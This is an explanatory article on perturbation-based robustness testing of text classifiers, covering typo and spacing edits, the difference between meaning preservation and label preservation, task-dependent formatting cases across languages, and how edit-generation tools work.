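# Robustness benchmarks for text classifiers: perturbing the input and separating formatting from meaning

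## What a perturbation test of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list. In the usual textbook case, sentiment labelling, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, mentions document sorting and spam detection as other common uses.

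A perturbation test checks whether a classifier's labels stay the same when a tester changes the surface of the text. Each edit, such as a typo in one word, a doubled space or a phrase in capitals, is called a perturbation. The edited review should be as favourable as it was before, and most readers would read it almost as quickly. If the label changes anyway, something is wrong, though finding the cause can take a lot of work.

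Researchers train and test text classifiers on labelled data, meaning texts paired with their correct labels. The labels come from hired annotators or from reviewers' own star ratings. Researchers divide the data into a training set and a test set, which they keep out of training. Accuracy is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly. Much of this work uses the IMDB film review dataset, which has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, so a classifier with 90% accuracy labels 22,500 of the test reviews correctly.

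There are now two common ways to get a classifier. The older one is fine-tuning, in which a team takes a general language model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, fine-tuned four models separately for each of five tasks. A classifier built this way has one output per label and cannot return anything else. The newer way is to skip the task-specific training and write a prompt that contains an instruction, the review, and a request to answer "positive" or "negative". Prompting is convenient, but the model produces text, so a scoring program has to find the label in it, and the test itself can fail at that step.

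### Why a typo is a bigger change than it looks

For both kinds of model, a tokenizer first cuts the string into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that every token comes from a fixed vocabulary and has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector of numbers. The model's input is these vectors rather than letters. Common words tend to have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rare ones into pieces.

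Misspelt words are usually rare. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) ran BERT's tokenizer on a review sentence praising a film "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature", before and after replacing a few letters with those on neighbouring keys. They give the full token lists, in which ## marks a piece that continues the word before it.

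| Original word | Tokens | With typo | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| its | its | 8ts | 8, ##ts |
| and | and | abd | abd |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |

The sentence goes from 13 tokens to 17, and "rather" now begins with the token "rat". Some typos change the tokens much less. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adv-BERT* that "robustnesss", with a third s, still contains the tokens "robust" and "##ness", plus an extra "##s", whereas "inspird" for "inspire" is split into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd".

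The effect of an added space depends on the tokenizer. BERT's tokenizer first splits the text at whitespace, so a second space between "human" and "nature" does not change the tokens, but a space inside "nature" always splits the word. Many other tokenizers keep the spaces. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes vocabularies that hold the same word under two IDs, one with a leading space and one without, and that can also treat the space as a separate token. For a model with such a vocabulary, an extra space that no reader would notice can change the input. *IndicDetect* (2026), a test of detectors for machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, includes an edit that adds one more space at randomly chosen gaps between words.

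Kumar and colleagues blame the tokenizer for BERT's trouble with typos, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They only swapped other tokenizers into a BERT that had learned its vectors with the original one, and the scores fell even on clean text. Altıntaş and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, training fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. The model that worked on single bytes was substantially more robust than the ones that used ordinary word pieces. The tokenizer therefore affects robustness, but it may not fully explain any particular failure.

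### The test in four steps

1. Take labelled items, normally an existing test set. Suppose one is the sentence about human nature, with the label "positive".
2. Edit each item by a defined rule, such as "replace 5% of the characters with a neighbouring key".
3. Keep the old labels. The sentence with "natuee" in it is still down as "positive".
4. Run the same model on both versions and compare the predictions.

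Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its label and $T$ the edit. Clean accuracy is the share of items with $f(x_i) = y_i$, and perturbed accuracy is the share with $f(T(x_i)) = y_i$. Moradi and Samwald tested four models on TREC, a set of questions that the model must sort by type. When they inserted a random letter into a word, the score of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) fell from 93.1 to 79.2. The score of ELMo, an older model that builds its representations of words from characters, fell from 84.8 to 80.4. ELMo had the lowest score of the four models on the clean questions but the highest on the edited ones.

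The requirement in step four to use the same model is easy to violate. Kumar and colleagues added typos to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test portions. On IMDB reviews, BERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.93 with no typos, 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced and 0.51 with 15%. The two lower scores therefore come from models that were also trained on misspelt reviews. They are useful to a company whose training data is as messy as its customers' messages, but they don't show how far the score of a model fine-tuned on clean reviews would fall.

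A perturbation test can also be run without labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the CheckList test suite, defines an invariance test as one in which the tester applies label-preserving edits and expects the prediction to stay the same. The test compares $f(x_i)$ with $f(T(x_i))$ and does not use $y_i$, so the researchers could run it on unlabelled tweets to airlines. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a tweet changed the predictions of three commercial sentiment services in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases, and those of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in 5.2% and 3.8%. Because the test does not use labels, a model passes if it makes the same wrong prediction both times.

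Both versions depend on the old label still being correct. A single typo in a long review almost never changes the correct label, but other edits may, depending on the task. One of Moradi and Samwald's edits turns a question about which planet "is known as" the red planet into one about which planet is not. The answer changes, but it is still a planet, so the question's type is the same. Adding "not" to a film review, however, will often reverse the correct label. Moradi and Samwald therefore say that testers should check edits to whole words, and relabel or remove any item whose label no longer fits. Otherwise, the test counts correct predictions as errors.

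Even when every edit preserves the correct label, a drop in accuracy can have several causes. The model may have relied on a surface feature that the edit removed. The edited text may be unlike anything in the training data, which is a form of distribution shift (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to). With a prompted model, the scoring program may have missed a correct answer. These problems need different fixes, but the drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

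### A short history

The method reached text classifiers partly by way of machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, fed misspelt French, German and Czech to translation systems. Some of the errors were real, collected from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. The rest were synthetic: swapped letters, scrambled word interiors, fully scrambled words and neighbouring-key typos. Because translation has no labels, they measured performance with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation, instead of accuracy. One German-to-English system, Nematus, scored 34.22 on clean text, 10.68 on natural errors and 3.39 when every word of four or more letters had two letters swapped. Belinkov and Bisk also gave a scrambled sentence to a German speaker who had never seen it, and the speaker translated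 it without trouble. One reader and one sentence don't prove much, but checking the edits against a human reader was a good idea.

In 2020 several groups did the same for classifiers. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020), by Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues at IBM Research, is the fullest of the early corruption benchmarks. Inspired by a 2019 benchmark of corrupted images, the team tested two models: FastText, a shallow classifier that averages word vectors, and a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They used four datasets, three of reviews and one (DBPedia) of encyclopedia entries to sort by category.

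| Dataset | Test items | Average words | FastText, clean accuracy | Bi-LSTM, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1,700 | 18 | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 233 | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| Yelp | 38,000 | 139 | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| DBPedia | 70,000 | 51 | 96.7% | 99.0% |

Desai and colleagues corrupted one, three, five or eight words per text with spelling errors (including homophones, such as "break" for "brake"), "noise" (such as stray symbols, emojis and spaces inside words) or synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. They picked the words either at random or with LIME, which ranks the words of a text by their importance to a given prediction. All the combinations came to 192 corrupted test sets.

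Accuracy fell as the number of corrupted words rose, and corrupting the words that LIME ranked highest generally reduced it more than corrupting random ones. The largest drops, up to 11.1% for FastText and 37.9% for the Bi-LSTM, were on SST2 with eight words corrupted. These figures need careful interpretation because an SST2 review averages 18 words and the procedure never corrupted stopwords such as "the" and "is", so eight corrupted words can be most of a review's content.

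In a side experiment in the same paper, deleting eight LIME-ranked words took the Bi-LSTM from 89.5% to 70.0%, roughly half the loss from the worst corruption. Deletion did more harm than corruption to FastText, bringing it down to 71.4%. So lost information could account for FastText's drop, while the Bi-LSTM seems to have done worse with a garbled word than with no word.

Desai and colleagues concede that spelling errors and noise could change a document's meaning, so the label assumption may not hold. They also lower-cased the text and removed nearly all its punctuation beforehand, so their results have little bearing on capitalization or punctuation.

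General test suites came next. CheckList (2020) included robustness to typos in a larger grid of tests that also covered negation, names and the order of events. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combined edited inputs with adversarial attacks, ready-made test sets and scores for subgroups of the data. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offered 20 general edits and 60 task-specific ones, covering 12 tasks, with human ratings of how plausible and grammatical each edit's results were. Gui, Wang and colleagues tested 95 models and systems and reported that almost all of them lost accuracy significantly.

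Since then, much of the attention has moved to prompted language models, where testers can edit the instruction and the list of answers as well as the item. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that older edits such as typos and spacing changes still lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, by several points on multiple-choice questions.

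### Who uses the results

Perturbation tests are mostly for teams that build or buy classifiers. Goel and colleagues spent three hours with a member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment system, and found that four edits imitating typing errors and paraphrases lowered its performance by 6%. They advised the team to train on additional, altered examples, and wrote a report for the member's colleagues. They also suggest rerunning old tests whenever the model changes, and using new findings to decide whether a model should stay in service. Buyers can also use the tests to choose between models. ELMo rose from last to first when the questions were misspelt, so a buyer who looked only at scores on clean text could choose the wrong model. How much these results matter depends on who is typing. Kumar and colleagues took up the subject because they were building a WhatsApp system to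 screen applicants for blue-collar jobs. Many of the applicants made frequent spelling mistakes on small phone keypads, and a misread answer could count against them.

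## Formatting, wording and meaning

Testers edit text in three ways. They might start with a one-sentence film review labelled "positive": "Kate Winslet is wonderful in this film".

| Kind of edit | Definition | Edited review |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting edit | A change to characters, spacing, capitals, punctuation or layout that leaves the words recoverable | Kate Winslet is wonderfull in this FILM |
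| Wording edit | A change of words or sentence structure by which the tester intends to keep the meaning | Kate Winslet is superb in this movie |
| Meaning edit | A change by which the tester intends to alter what the text says, and usually its correct label | Kate Winslet is dreadful in this film |

"Recoverable" means that a reader can work out the original words from the edited text. Some typos aren't recoverable. If a program that replaces random letters turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing", the reader can't tell that the original word was "now". This change isn't a formatting edit, even if the same rule produced hundreds of harmless typos elsewhere in the test set.

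The definitions of wording and meaning edits refer to the tester's intention because the results don't always match it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined the output of TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One of its wording edits changed the meaning of a film review, turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

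Large collections of edits mix all three kinds. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) contains 117 edits from researchers who contributed code in return for co-authorship. They include changes to case, whitespace and punctuation, as well as synonym swaps, antonym swaps and the removal of negations. Annotators tagged the edits by hand for their effect on meaning, using tags such as "always preserved", "possibly changed" and "always changed". Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that these tags depend on the annotator's interpretation. They don't require strict logical equivalence, and accept "quasi-paraphrases", which say roughly the same thing, along with human mistakes and artificial spellings that people can still read without ambiguity.

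A large drop in accuracy does not reliably show that an edit changed the meaning. Dhole and colleagues found that the 22 edits with the most meaning-preserving tag lowered scores more, on average, than the 20 edits tagged as possibly changing the meaning. Edits to characters may explain part of this. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a RoBERTa model's score fell by 31% after the one character-level edit in the comparison, and by an average of 4.4% after 30 edits to individual words. One character-level edit is weak evidence, but it also lowered scores more than the average word-level edit on the other three datasets.

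### Meaning preservation and label preservation

Suppose a tester replaces "Kate Winslet" with "Emma Thompson" in the review. This changes the meaning, because the sentence now praises a different actor, who may not even be in the film. The review is still favourable, though, so the correct label is still "positive".

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes meaning preservation from label preservation. An edit preserves meaning if the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$ mean the same thing, and it preserves the label if their correct labels, $y$ and $y'$, are the same. An edit that changes the meaning does not always change the label.

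Ribeiro and colleagues used edits like the Winslet one in CheckList. They swapped people's names in tweets to airlines, for example "Erin" for "Sharon" in a tweet that thanked an airport agent, and the predictions of five sentiment models changed in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases. Every edit altered what the tweet said, but these changes all count as failures because the name has no bearing on whether the customer is pleased.

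A change can also keep the meaning but alter the correct label. Morris and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" can move a passage from one category to the other. Spelling can have the same effect. Ribeiro and colleagues treated "organized" and "organised" as interchangeable when they tested whether models could recognize duplicate questions. That is reasonable for that task, but it would be a mistake in a test of a classifier that separates American from British writing.

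Only label preservation matters for scoring. Requiring the meaning to stay the same would rule out the change to the actor's name, which keeps the label, and allow the change involving "wherefore", which doesn't. Testers still rely on meaning preservation, with some justification, because texts that say the same thing have the same label in sentiment, topic and most other common tasks. One check of the meaning can therefore serve several tasks, whereas testers have to check the labels again for every new task.

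### Invariance, and which edits a task permits

For a classifier $f$, an edit $T$ and a text $x$, the invariance that CheckList tests for is

$$f(T(x)) = f(x).$$

No good classifier satisfies this for every possible $T$, since turning "wonderful" into "dreadful" is also an edit. The tester therefore needs a set of permitted edits. Let $g(x)$ be the correct label of $x$ for the task in question. An edit $T$ is permitted on $x$ when

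$$g(T(x)) = g(x).$$

The function $g$ belongs to the task, so the set of permitted edits depends on the task. Changing a name in an airline tweet leaves the label the same, but this isn't always true in duplicate question detection, where the classifier decides whether two questions ask the same thing. In CheckList's example, if the tester changes "Hillary Clinton" to "Nicole Perez" in both questions, the label should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the predictions of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa changed in 11.8% and 9.4% of these cases, respectively. If the tester changes the name in only one question, the two questions are about different people and are no longer duplicates.

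Whether an edit changes the correct label also depends on which labels the classifier uses. Dhole and colleagues mention changing "happy" to "very happy", which they describe as more relevant to sentiment analysis than to summarization. This edit doesn't change the label if the only options are "positive" and "negative", but it might raise the correct rating from four to five if the classifier predicts one to five stars.

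*The King is Naked* (2021) defines semantic robustness relative to a particular edit rule and a particular task. Under this definition, the claim that a model is "robust to changes of case" is incomplete without a specified task.

An edit can also be permitted for some items and not others. For example, lower-casing may be safe for all but one of 1,000 reviews. Approving the rule in general therefore does not show that $g(T(x)) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in the test set.

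A classifier that labels every text "positive" is invariant to all edits. This is one reason some testers also use contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct label.

### The four constraints of Morris and colleagues

Much of the thinking about valid edits comes from work on adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for an edit that makes a classifier mislabel a text it had labelled correctly. In 2020 researchers didn't agree on what counted as a successful attack, so Morris and colleagues proposed a common definition. The edit has to achieve the attacker's goal, such as getting any wrong label, and satisfy constraints $C_1, \ldots, C_n$. Each constraint is a yes-or-no function of the original and the edited text. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four categories and illustrate each with an edit of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that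 breaks it.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The edited text keeps the meaning | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The edit doesn't make the grammar worse | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", and "compare" gains several stray letters and a symbol |
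| Non-suspicion | The text looks as if nobody has modified it | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Attackers choose which constraints to satisfy, depending on their goal. For example, someone who wants to get a plagiarized paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Attacks that misspell words sacrifice grammaticality and try to satisfy the other three constraints, while attacks that paraphrase whole sentences sacrifice overlap with the original text.

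Testers often measure overlap with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. It is easy to compute but a poor guide to meaning. Changing "film" to "movie" takes five edits, while changing "now" to "not" takes one.

The semantics constraint comes closest to ensuring that the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues say that the correct output doesn't change as long as the meaning doesn't, apart from exceptions like "wherefore". But the constraint would also reject the change from Winslet to Thompson, which is a good edit for testing a sentiment classifier. A tester who wants to use such edits should replace the semantics constraint with a requirement that the correct label stay the same. Wording attacks often violate the constraints that their designers claim to meet, as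 Morris and colleagues found when they asked people to rate the edited texts.

### Whether readers may notice the edit

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually require that people can't see the change to an image. This is practical because an attacker can alter a few pixels so slightly that the original and altered images look identical. Researchers disagree about whether the same requirement makes sense for text.

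*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that people must not easily notice the edit, and recommends automatic substitutes for human judges, who are slow and expensive. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), explains that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and broken syntax, so an attack that relies on such errors is unlikely to work on a real system. The survey accepts visible errors only when the purpose is to train a more robust model.

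Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue instead that security research should start from what real attackers want. Their main example, as reported by Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, is a person trying to get an offensive post past a content filter. This person needs readers to understand the insult but has little reason to care whether they notice the odd spelling.

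Some of this disagreement is about terminology. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the reader doesn't see the edit, from semantic imperceptibility, where the reader finds the same meaning in both versions. A synonym swap is meant to be imperceptible only in the semantic sense. Wang and colleagues observe that edits to text are almost always visible, and that attackers typically commit to keeping the meaning instead.

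Two different texts can look the same on screen, so Morris and colleagues go slightly too far when they claim that different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width, and *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling*, a Unicode Consortium document, describes two of them as invisible in most contexts. If someone inserts one into "good", most screens will show the same word, although the string has changed and the tokens may have too.

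The non-suspicion constraint is a compromise that allows visible typos as long as readers don't conclude that someone has tampered with the text. Morris and colleagues note that this depends on the context, since a sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework could look strange in an academic paper. They add that suspicion doesn't matter at all when people download an illegal PDF, because they know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Tonni and colleagues defend the constraint for phishing emails and fake reviews, which have to get past a filter and then convince a human. They also point out that suspicion comes in degrees. In one of their examples, a film review, changing "graced" to "gaced" looks like an ordinary slip, but changing "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies" looks like the work of a machine.

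Whether an edit must avoid suspicion seems to depend on whether someone would act differently after noticing it. In phishing someone would, but in a perturbation benchmark usually no one would. A tester who wants to know how a classifier handles messages typed on small phones should use typos that look like typos. The job applicants for whom Kumar and colleagues built their system weren't trying to hide anything. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, and the tester can drop the non-suspicion requirement as long as the label is still correct. An edit can also go unnoticed and still make the label wrong. Readers can easily miss a deleted comma, which sometimes changes who a sentence is addressed to.

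### Hard cases

The edits below change only capitals, punctuation, spacing or layout. Each is harmless for one task but harmful for another.

| Edit | What happens to the meaning | Task in which the label survives | Task in which the label may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They warned us" becomes "THEY WARNED US" | "US" could now be the country | Sentiment | Finding messages that mention the United States |
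| "Polish glasses" becomes "polish glasses" | Glassware from Poland becomes a cleaning job | Spam detection | Sorting shop searches into tableware and cleaning products |
| "Can you call, Anna?" becomes "Can you call Anna?" | Anna goes from making the call to receiving it | Detecting requests | Identifying the person addressed |
| "what a gReAt FiLm" becomes "what a great film" | The mockery disappears | Sorting posts by subject | Sentiment |

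Context often resolves the first two. In a news story about "us troops" in Europe, any reader will restore the capitals. A two-word search query has no such context, and many people type their searches in lower case, so a shop's classifier will receive "polish glasses" even if no tester writes it.

Removing the mocking capitals can turn a sneer into praise, and adding them can do the reverse. NL-Augmenter includes an edit that capitalizes random letters, so a tester who applies it to sincere reviews may make some of them look sarcastic. Readers will probably disagree about which ones, so the correct label becomes uncertain and may also change.

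Capitals can also mark stress, and stress can decide whether a sentence is true. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) explains that "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in the stressed word, and marked the stress with capitals, bold, italics or underlining. He then tested whether language models gave a higher probability to the sentence that fitted the context. All seventeen models, from 600 million to 35 billion parameters, did better than chance, so they had evidently learned something about what this formatting means. Lower-casing the two sentences about Mary makes them identical. This doesn't matter for a sentiment classifier,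 since neither sentence expresses an opinion, but a classifier that labels claims as true or false can no longer distinguish them.

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* notes that some languages, such as German and Russian, use wider spacing between letters for emphasis. An edit that puts spaces inside a word may therefore look like random noise to an English-speaking tester but like emphasis to a German reader. The edit wouldn't change the subject of a German post, but it might change the correct label for how strongly the writer feels.

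### Layout

In the programming language Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together. Both of these programs add up a list of prices:

```python
total = 0
for price in [2, 3, 5]:
    total = total + price
    print(total)
```

```python
total = 0
for price in [2, 3, 5]:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

In the upper program, the last line is part of the loop and runs once for each price, so the output is 2, 5 and 10. In the lower program, the last line is missing its four-space indent, so it is outside the loop and the output is only 10. A classifier that identifies the programming language should give both programs the same label, but one that checks whether the code prints a single total should give them different labels.

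Line breaks can do similar work in ordinary writing. Imagine a note on a takeaway order:

```text
No:
onions
pickles

Ketchup
```

The blank line ends the list of things to leave out, so the customer probably wants ketchup. If a clean-up program deletes the blank line, ketchup appears to be on that list with the onions and pickles, even though the words and their order haven't changed. The deletion is harmless if the classifier only has to separate orders from complaints, but not if the classifier has to decide whether the customer wants ketchup.

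### Writing systems with different rules

Rules designed for English can fail in other languages. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and readers mostly ignore a stray one, but occasionally a space settles an ambiguity. The characters 南京市长江大桥 normally refer to the Yangtze River Bridge in Nanjing. With a space after the third character (南京市 长江大桥), this is the only natural reading. With a space after the fourth (南京市长 江大桥), the text names a mayor of Nanjing called Jiang Daqiao. Both versions are neutral, so a sentiment label stays correct, but the correct label could change if the task is to sort headlines into transport and politics.

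Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, including the syllables of a single word. "Đất nước" is one word meaning "country". Deleting its space creates a misspelling that readers can easily correct. The topic of a news story stays the same, but a classifier that grades pupils' spelling should change its answer. A synonym-replacement rule that treats every space as a word boundary is riskier, because it can replace half of "đất nước" with a synonym for that syllable alone.

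Persian uses one of the invisible characters mentioned above, the zero-width non-joiner. Persian letters normally connect to their neighbours, and the non-joiner breaks the connection without adding a visible space. The Unicode Consortium says that Persian spelling sometimes requires this. Removing the non-joiner can change a word's meaning. The same six letters spell *nāme-i*, "a letter", with a non-joiner after the fourth, and can be read as *nāmhā-ye*, "names of", without it. Programs that clean up text often strip out zero-width characters, which is usually safe in English. In Persian, this would rarely affect the sentiment of a film review, but it could affect a classifier that sorts requests to a public office by whether they concern a letter or a list of names.

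In several of these cases, the edit changes the meaning without changing any words. "Formatting" therefore describes where in a text the tester made the edit, and doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. A tester who calls an edit harmless has to say which task it is harmless for, and should look at the items it changes.

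## How character, spacing and layout changes are generated

Most formatting edits come from short programs that pick a place in the text, usually at random, and change the characters there by a fixed rule. A classifier's score depends on the rule and also on settings that are easy to overlook, such as how many edits the program makes and in what order.

### Typing errors

Moradi and Samwald state their rules in full, so their suite is a good place to start. To imitate a finger landing on the wrong key, their program takes four steps:

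1. Pick a word in the text at random.
2. Pick one of its characters at random.
3. Replace that character with one from an adjacent key.
4. Repeat until the text has as many edits as the tester allows, which may be only one.

The other typing errors differ mainly in the third step. These examples come from TREC, the set of questions to sort by type.

| Edit | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
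| Neighbouring key | Replace a character with one from an adjacent key | Prime Minister | Prime Monister |
| Swap | Exchange a character with the one to its left or right | language | lnaguage |
| Delete | Remove a character, but never the first or last | discovered | discovred |
| Insert | Add a random character, but never at the start or end | first | firsdt |
| Repeat | Copy a character and put the copy right after it | hearts | heartts |

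The insertion and deletion rules also skip words of one or two letters. Protecting short words and the ends of longer ones probably keeps the altered text readable.

Dhole and colleagues include a similar edit in NL-Augmenter, called "Butter Fingers", with a looser rule about which keys count as close. Their examples include "relauion" for "relation" and "indicatx" for "indicate". On an English keyboard, U is two keys along from T, and X is two rows below E, so typists presumably make these slips less often than they hit R or Y for T. The right keyboard layout depends on the language. NL-Augmenter has a version for several Indian languages that uses the standard InScript layout, and one for Chinese that replaces characters with others spelled similarly in pinyin, the Latin-letter system that many people use to type Chinese.

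### Errors from real writers

A program that picks words to misspell at random is as likely to choose "first" as "fluorescent", whereas people have more trouble with long or irregular words. People also write words as they sound and mix up "its" and "it's".

One alternative to random typos is to copy errors that people have made. Moradi and Samwald's program looks up each word in Wikipedia's list of common misspellings and substitutes the misspelled form, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent". This method can't change a text that contains none of the listed words, whereas random typos can be added to any text in any quantity.

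Another remedy is to write rules that imitate the errors people make. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research with a catalogue of 68 edits. One of them, "realistic typos", mixes keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled and dropped letters, confused vowels, phonetic spellings and wrong capitals. The results aren't always realistic. In one example, "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?", and a language model's preferred answer changed from "flexible" to "brittle". Another edit uses a language model to rewrite the text with human-looking typos.

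Moradi and Samwald's scores allow a rough comparison of random and real errors. On TREC, RoBERTa scored 93.1 on clean questions, between 76.3 and 80.8 with the five random typing errors in the table, and 60.5 with misspellings from Wikipedia's list. At face value, the real misspellings lowered the score about twice as much as the random errors, or more. This is odd, because RoBERTa was trained on a lot of web text, which probably contained the misspelling "florescent" far more often than the random error "firsdt".

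The comparison may not be fair, because only questions that contain a listed word can receive a listed misspelling, so the scores may come from different questions. Moradi and Samwald report these scores for a limit of one edit per text, but their description of the misspelling rule doesn't mention stopping after one word. In Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, by contrast, real errors did less harm than swapped letters, but the amount of noise differed there too. A better experiment would misspell the same words in the same texts, once as people do and once at random.

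### Capitals, spaces and punctuation

Moradi and Samwald's rule for capitals reverses the case of either the first letter or every letter of a random word, as in "How many hearts does an OCTOPUS have?" An edit from Dhole and colleagues reverses the case of scattered letters ("anImated dark faNtasy"). Tran adds edits that put the whole text in capitals or capitalize the first letter of every word.

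Dhole and colleagues point out that changing the case doesn't work as a test of "uncased" models, which convert all text to lower case before processing it. The conversion guarantees such a model a perfect score whatever it has learned, although its users still benefit from the robustness to case.

The next table shows the main edits to spaces and punctuation, with each space shown as a dot. The rule for runs of spaces comes from Romanou and colleagues, and the others are in Tran's catalogue.

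| Edit | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a space | Add a second space at some of the gaps between words | human·nature | human··nature |
| Add runs of spaces | After a character, with probability 0.1, add 1 to 10 spaces | human·nature | human····nature |
| Split a word | Put a space inside a word | rather | rat·her |
| Merge words | Remove the space between two neighbouring words | human·nature | humannature |
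| Space out punctuation | Put spaces around punctuation marks | Well,·yes | Well·,·yes |
| Drop apostrophes | Remove them from contractions and possessives | don't | dont |
| Drop final punctuation | Remove the mark that ends a sentence, and lower-case the sentence's first letter | It·works. | it·works |

Romanou and colleagues say in one place that the runs of spaces go between words and in another that they follow "a given character", so the rule is ambiguous. If the program can add a run after any character, it will also split words, which is a much harsher edit. Tran's rule for final punctuation changes capitals as well as punctuation, so a tester who sees accuracy fall can't tell which change was responsible.

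Splitting and merging words requires a rule for how to make each change and a rate for how often to apply it. Romanou and colleagues apply each change to a word with probability 0.3, so they would split about six words in a 20-word text.

Cleaning a text is also a perturbation if the model was trained on uncleaned text. Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, tested five ordinary cleaning steps. They expanded contractions ("can't" to "can not"), deleted everything except letters, digits and spaces, deleted leftover single characters, reduced multiple spaces to one, and lower-cased the text. On the SST2 film reviews, this reduced the number of words and symbols by about 8%, from 32,891 to 30,277.

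BERT fine-tuned on raw TREC questions scored 97.2% on raw questions and 93.0% on cleaned ones. BERT fine-tuned on cleaned questions scored 96.2% on cleaned questions and 86.4% on raw ones. This mismatch can easily happen in practice, for example if one team cleans the training data and another forgets to clean customer messages.

### Substituted characters and padding

A program substitutes characters using a table of replacements. Tran's catalogue includes tables that turn "e" into "3" and a Latin "a" into the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Other edits add accents, remove them ("café" to "cafe"), or replace ordinary letters with the wide versions that Unicode provides for use with Chinese and Japanese characters.

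Some replacements look more like the original than others. The Cyrillic letter is identical on most screens, but one of Dhole and colleagues' edits can replace "y" with "v", which would turn "yet" into "vet". That edit lowered a RoBERTa model's accuracy on SST2 from 94% to 56%. Dhole and colleagues suggest that similar errors could appear when optical character recognition (OCR) software reads a scanned page. Gui and colleagues' TextFlint includes an OCR edit, and its sample settings file sets the edit's rate to 0.3.

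Padding leaves the text itself alone and adds characters at both ends. Romanou and colleagues use five spaces, five quotation marks or five line breaks at each end. With quotation marks, the result looks like this:

```text
"""""What is the capital of France?"""""
```

### Line breaks, lists and markup

Tran's layout edits imitate what happens when people copy text from one program to another. Line wrapping breaks the text at a fixed width, as some email programs do. At 20 characters, "Which statement best describes a property of water?" becomes:

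```text
Which statement best
describes a property
of water?
```

A second edit replaces the numbers at the start of list items with dashes, so "1. onions" becomes "- onions". This is safe for a shopping list but not for instructions that later refer to "step 2". A third edit removes the symbols that Markdown uses to mark headings, bold type and other formatting. It turns `**not** suitable` into "not suitable", which loses the writer's emphasis. A fourth adds the Markdown symbols for computer code, so a model may treat an ordinary review as code.

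### How the tokens change

Kumar and colleagues ran a review sentence containing the phrase "something rather beautiful" through BERT's tokenizer. A typo and an inserted space can split "rather" at the same point but produce different tokens.

| Edit | Text | BERT tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | something rather beautiful | something, rather, beautiful |
| Neighbouring key | something rathee beautiful | something, rat, ##hee, beautiful |
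| Space inside a word | something rat her beautiful | something, rat, her, beautiful |

In "rathee", the ## mark still shows that the two pieces belong to one word. Adding a space to "rather" removes that mark, and the model receives two common words, "rat" and "her", that are unrelated to the review.

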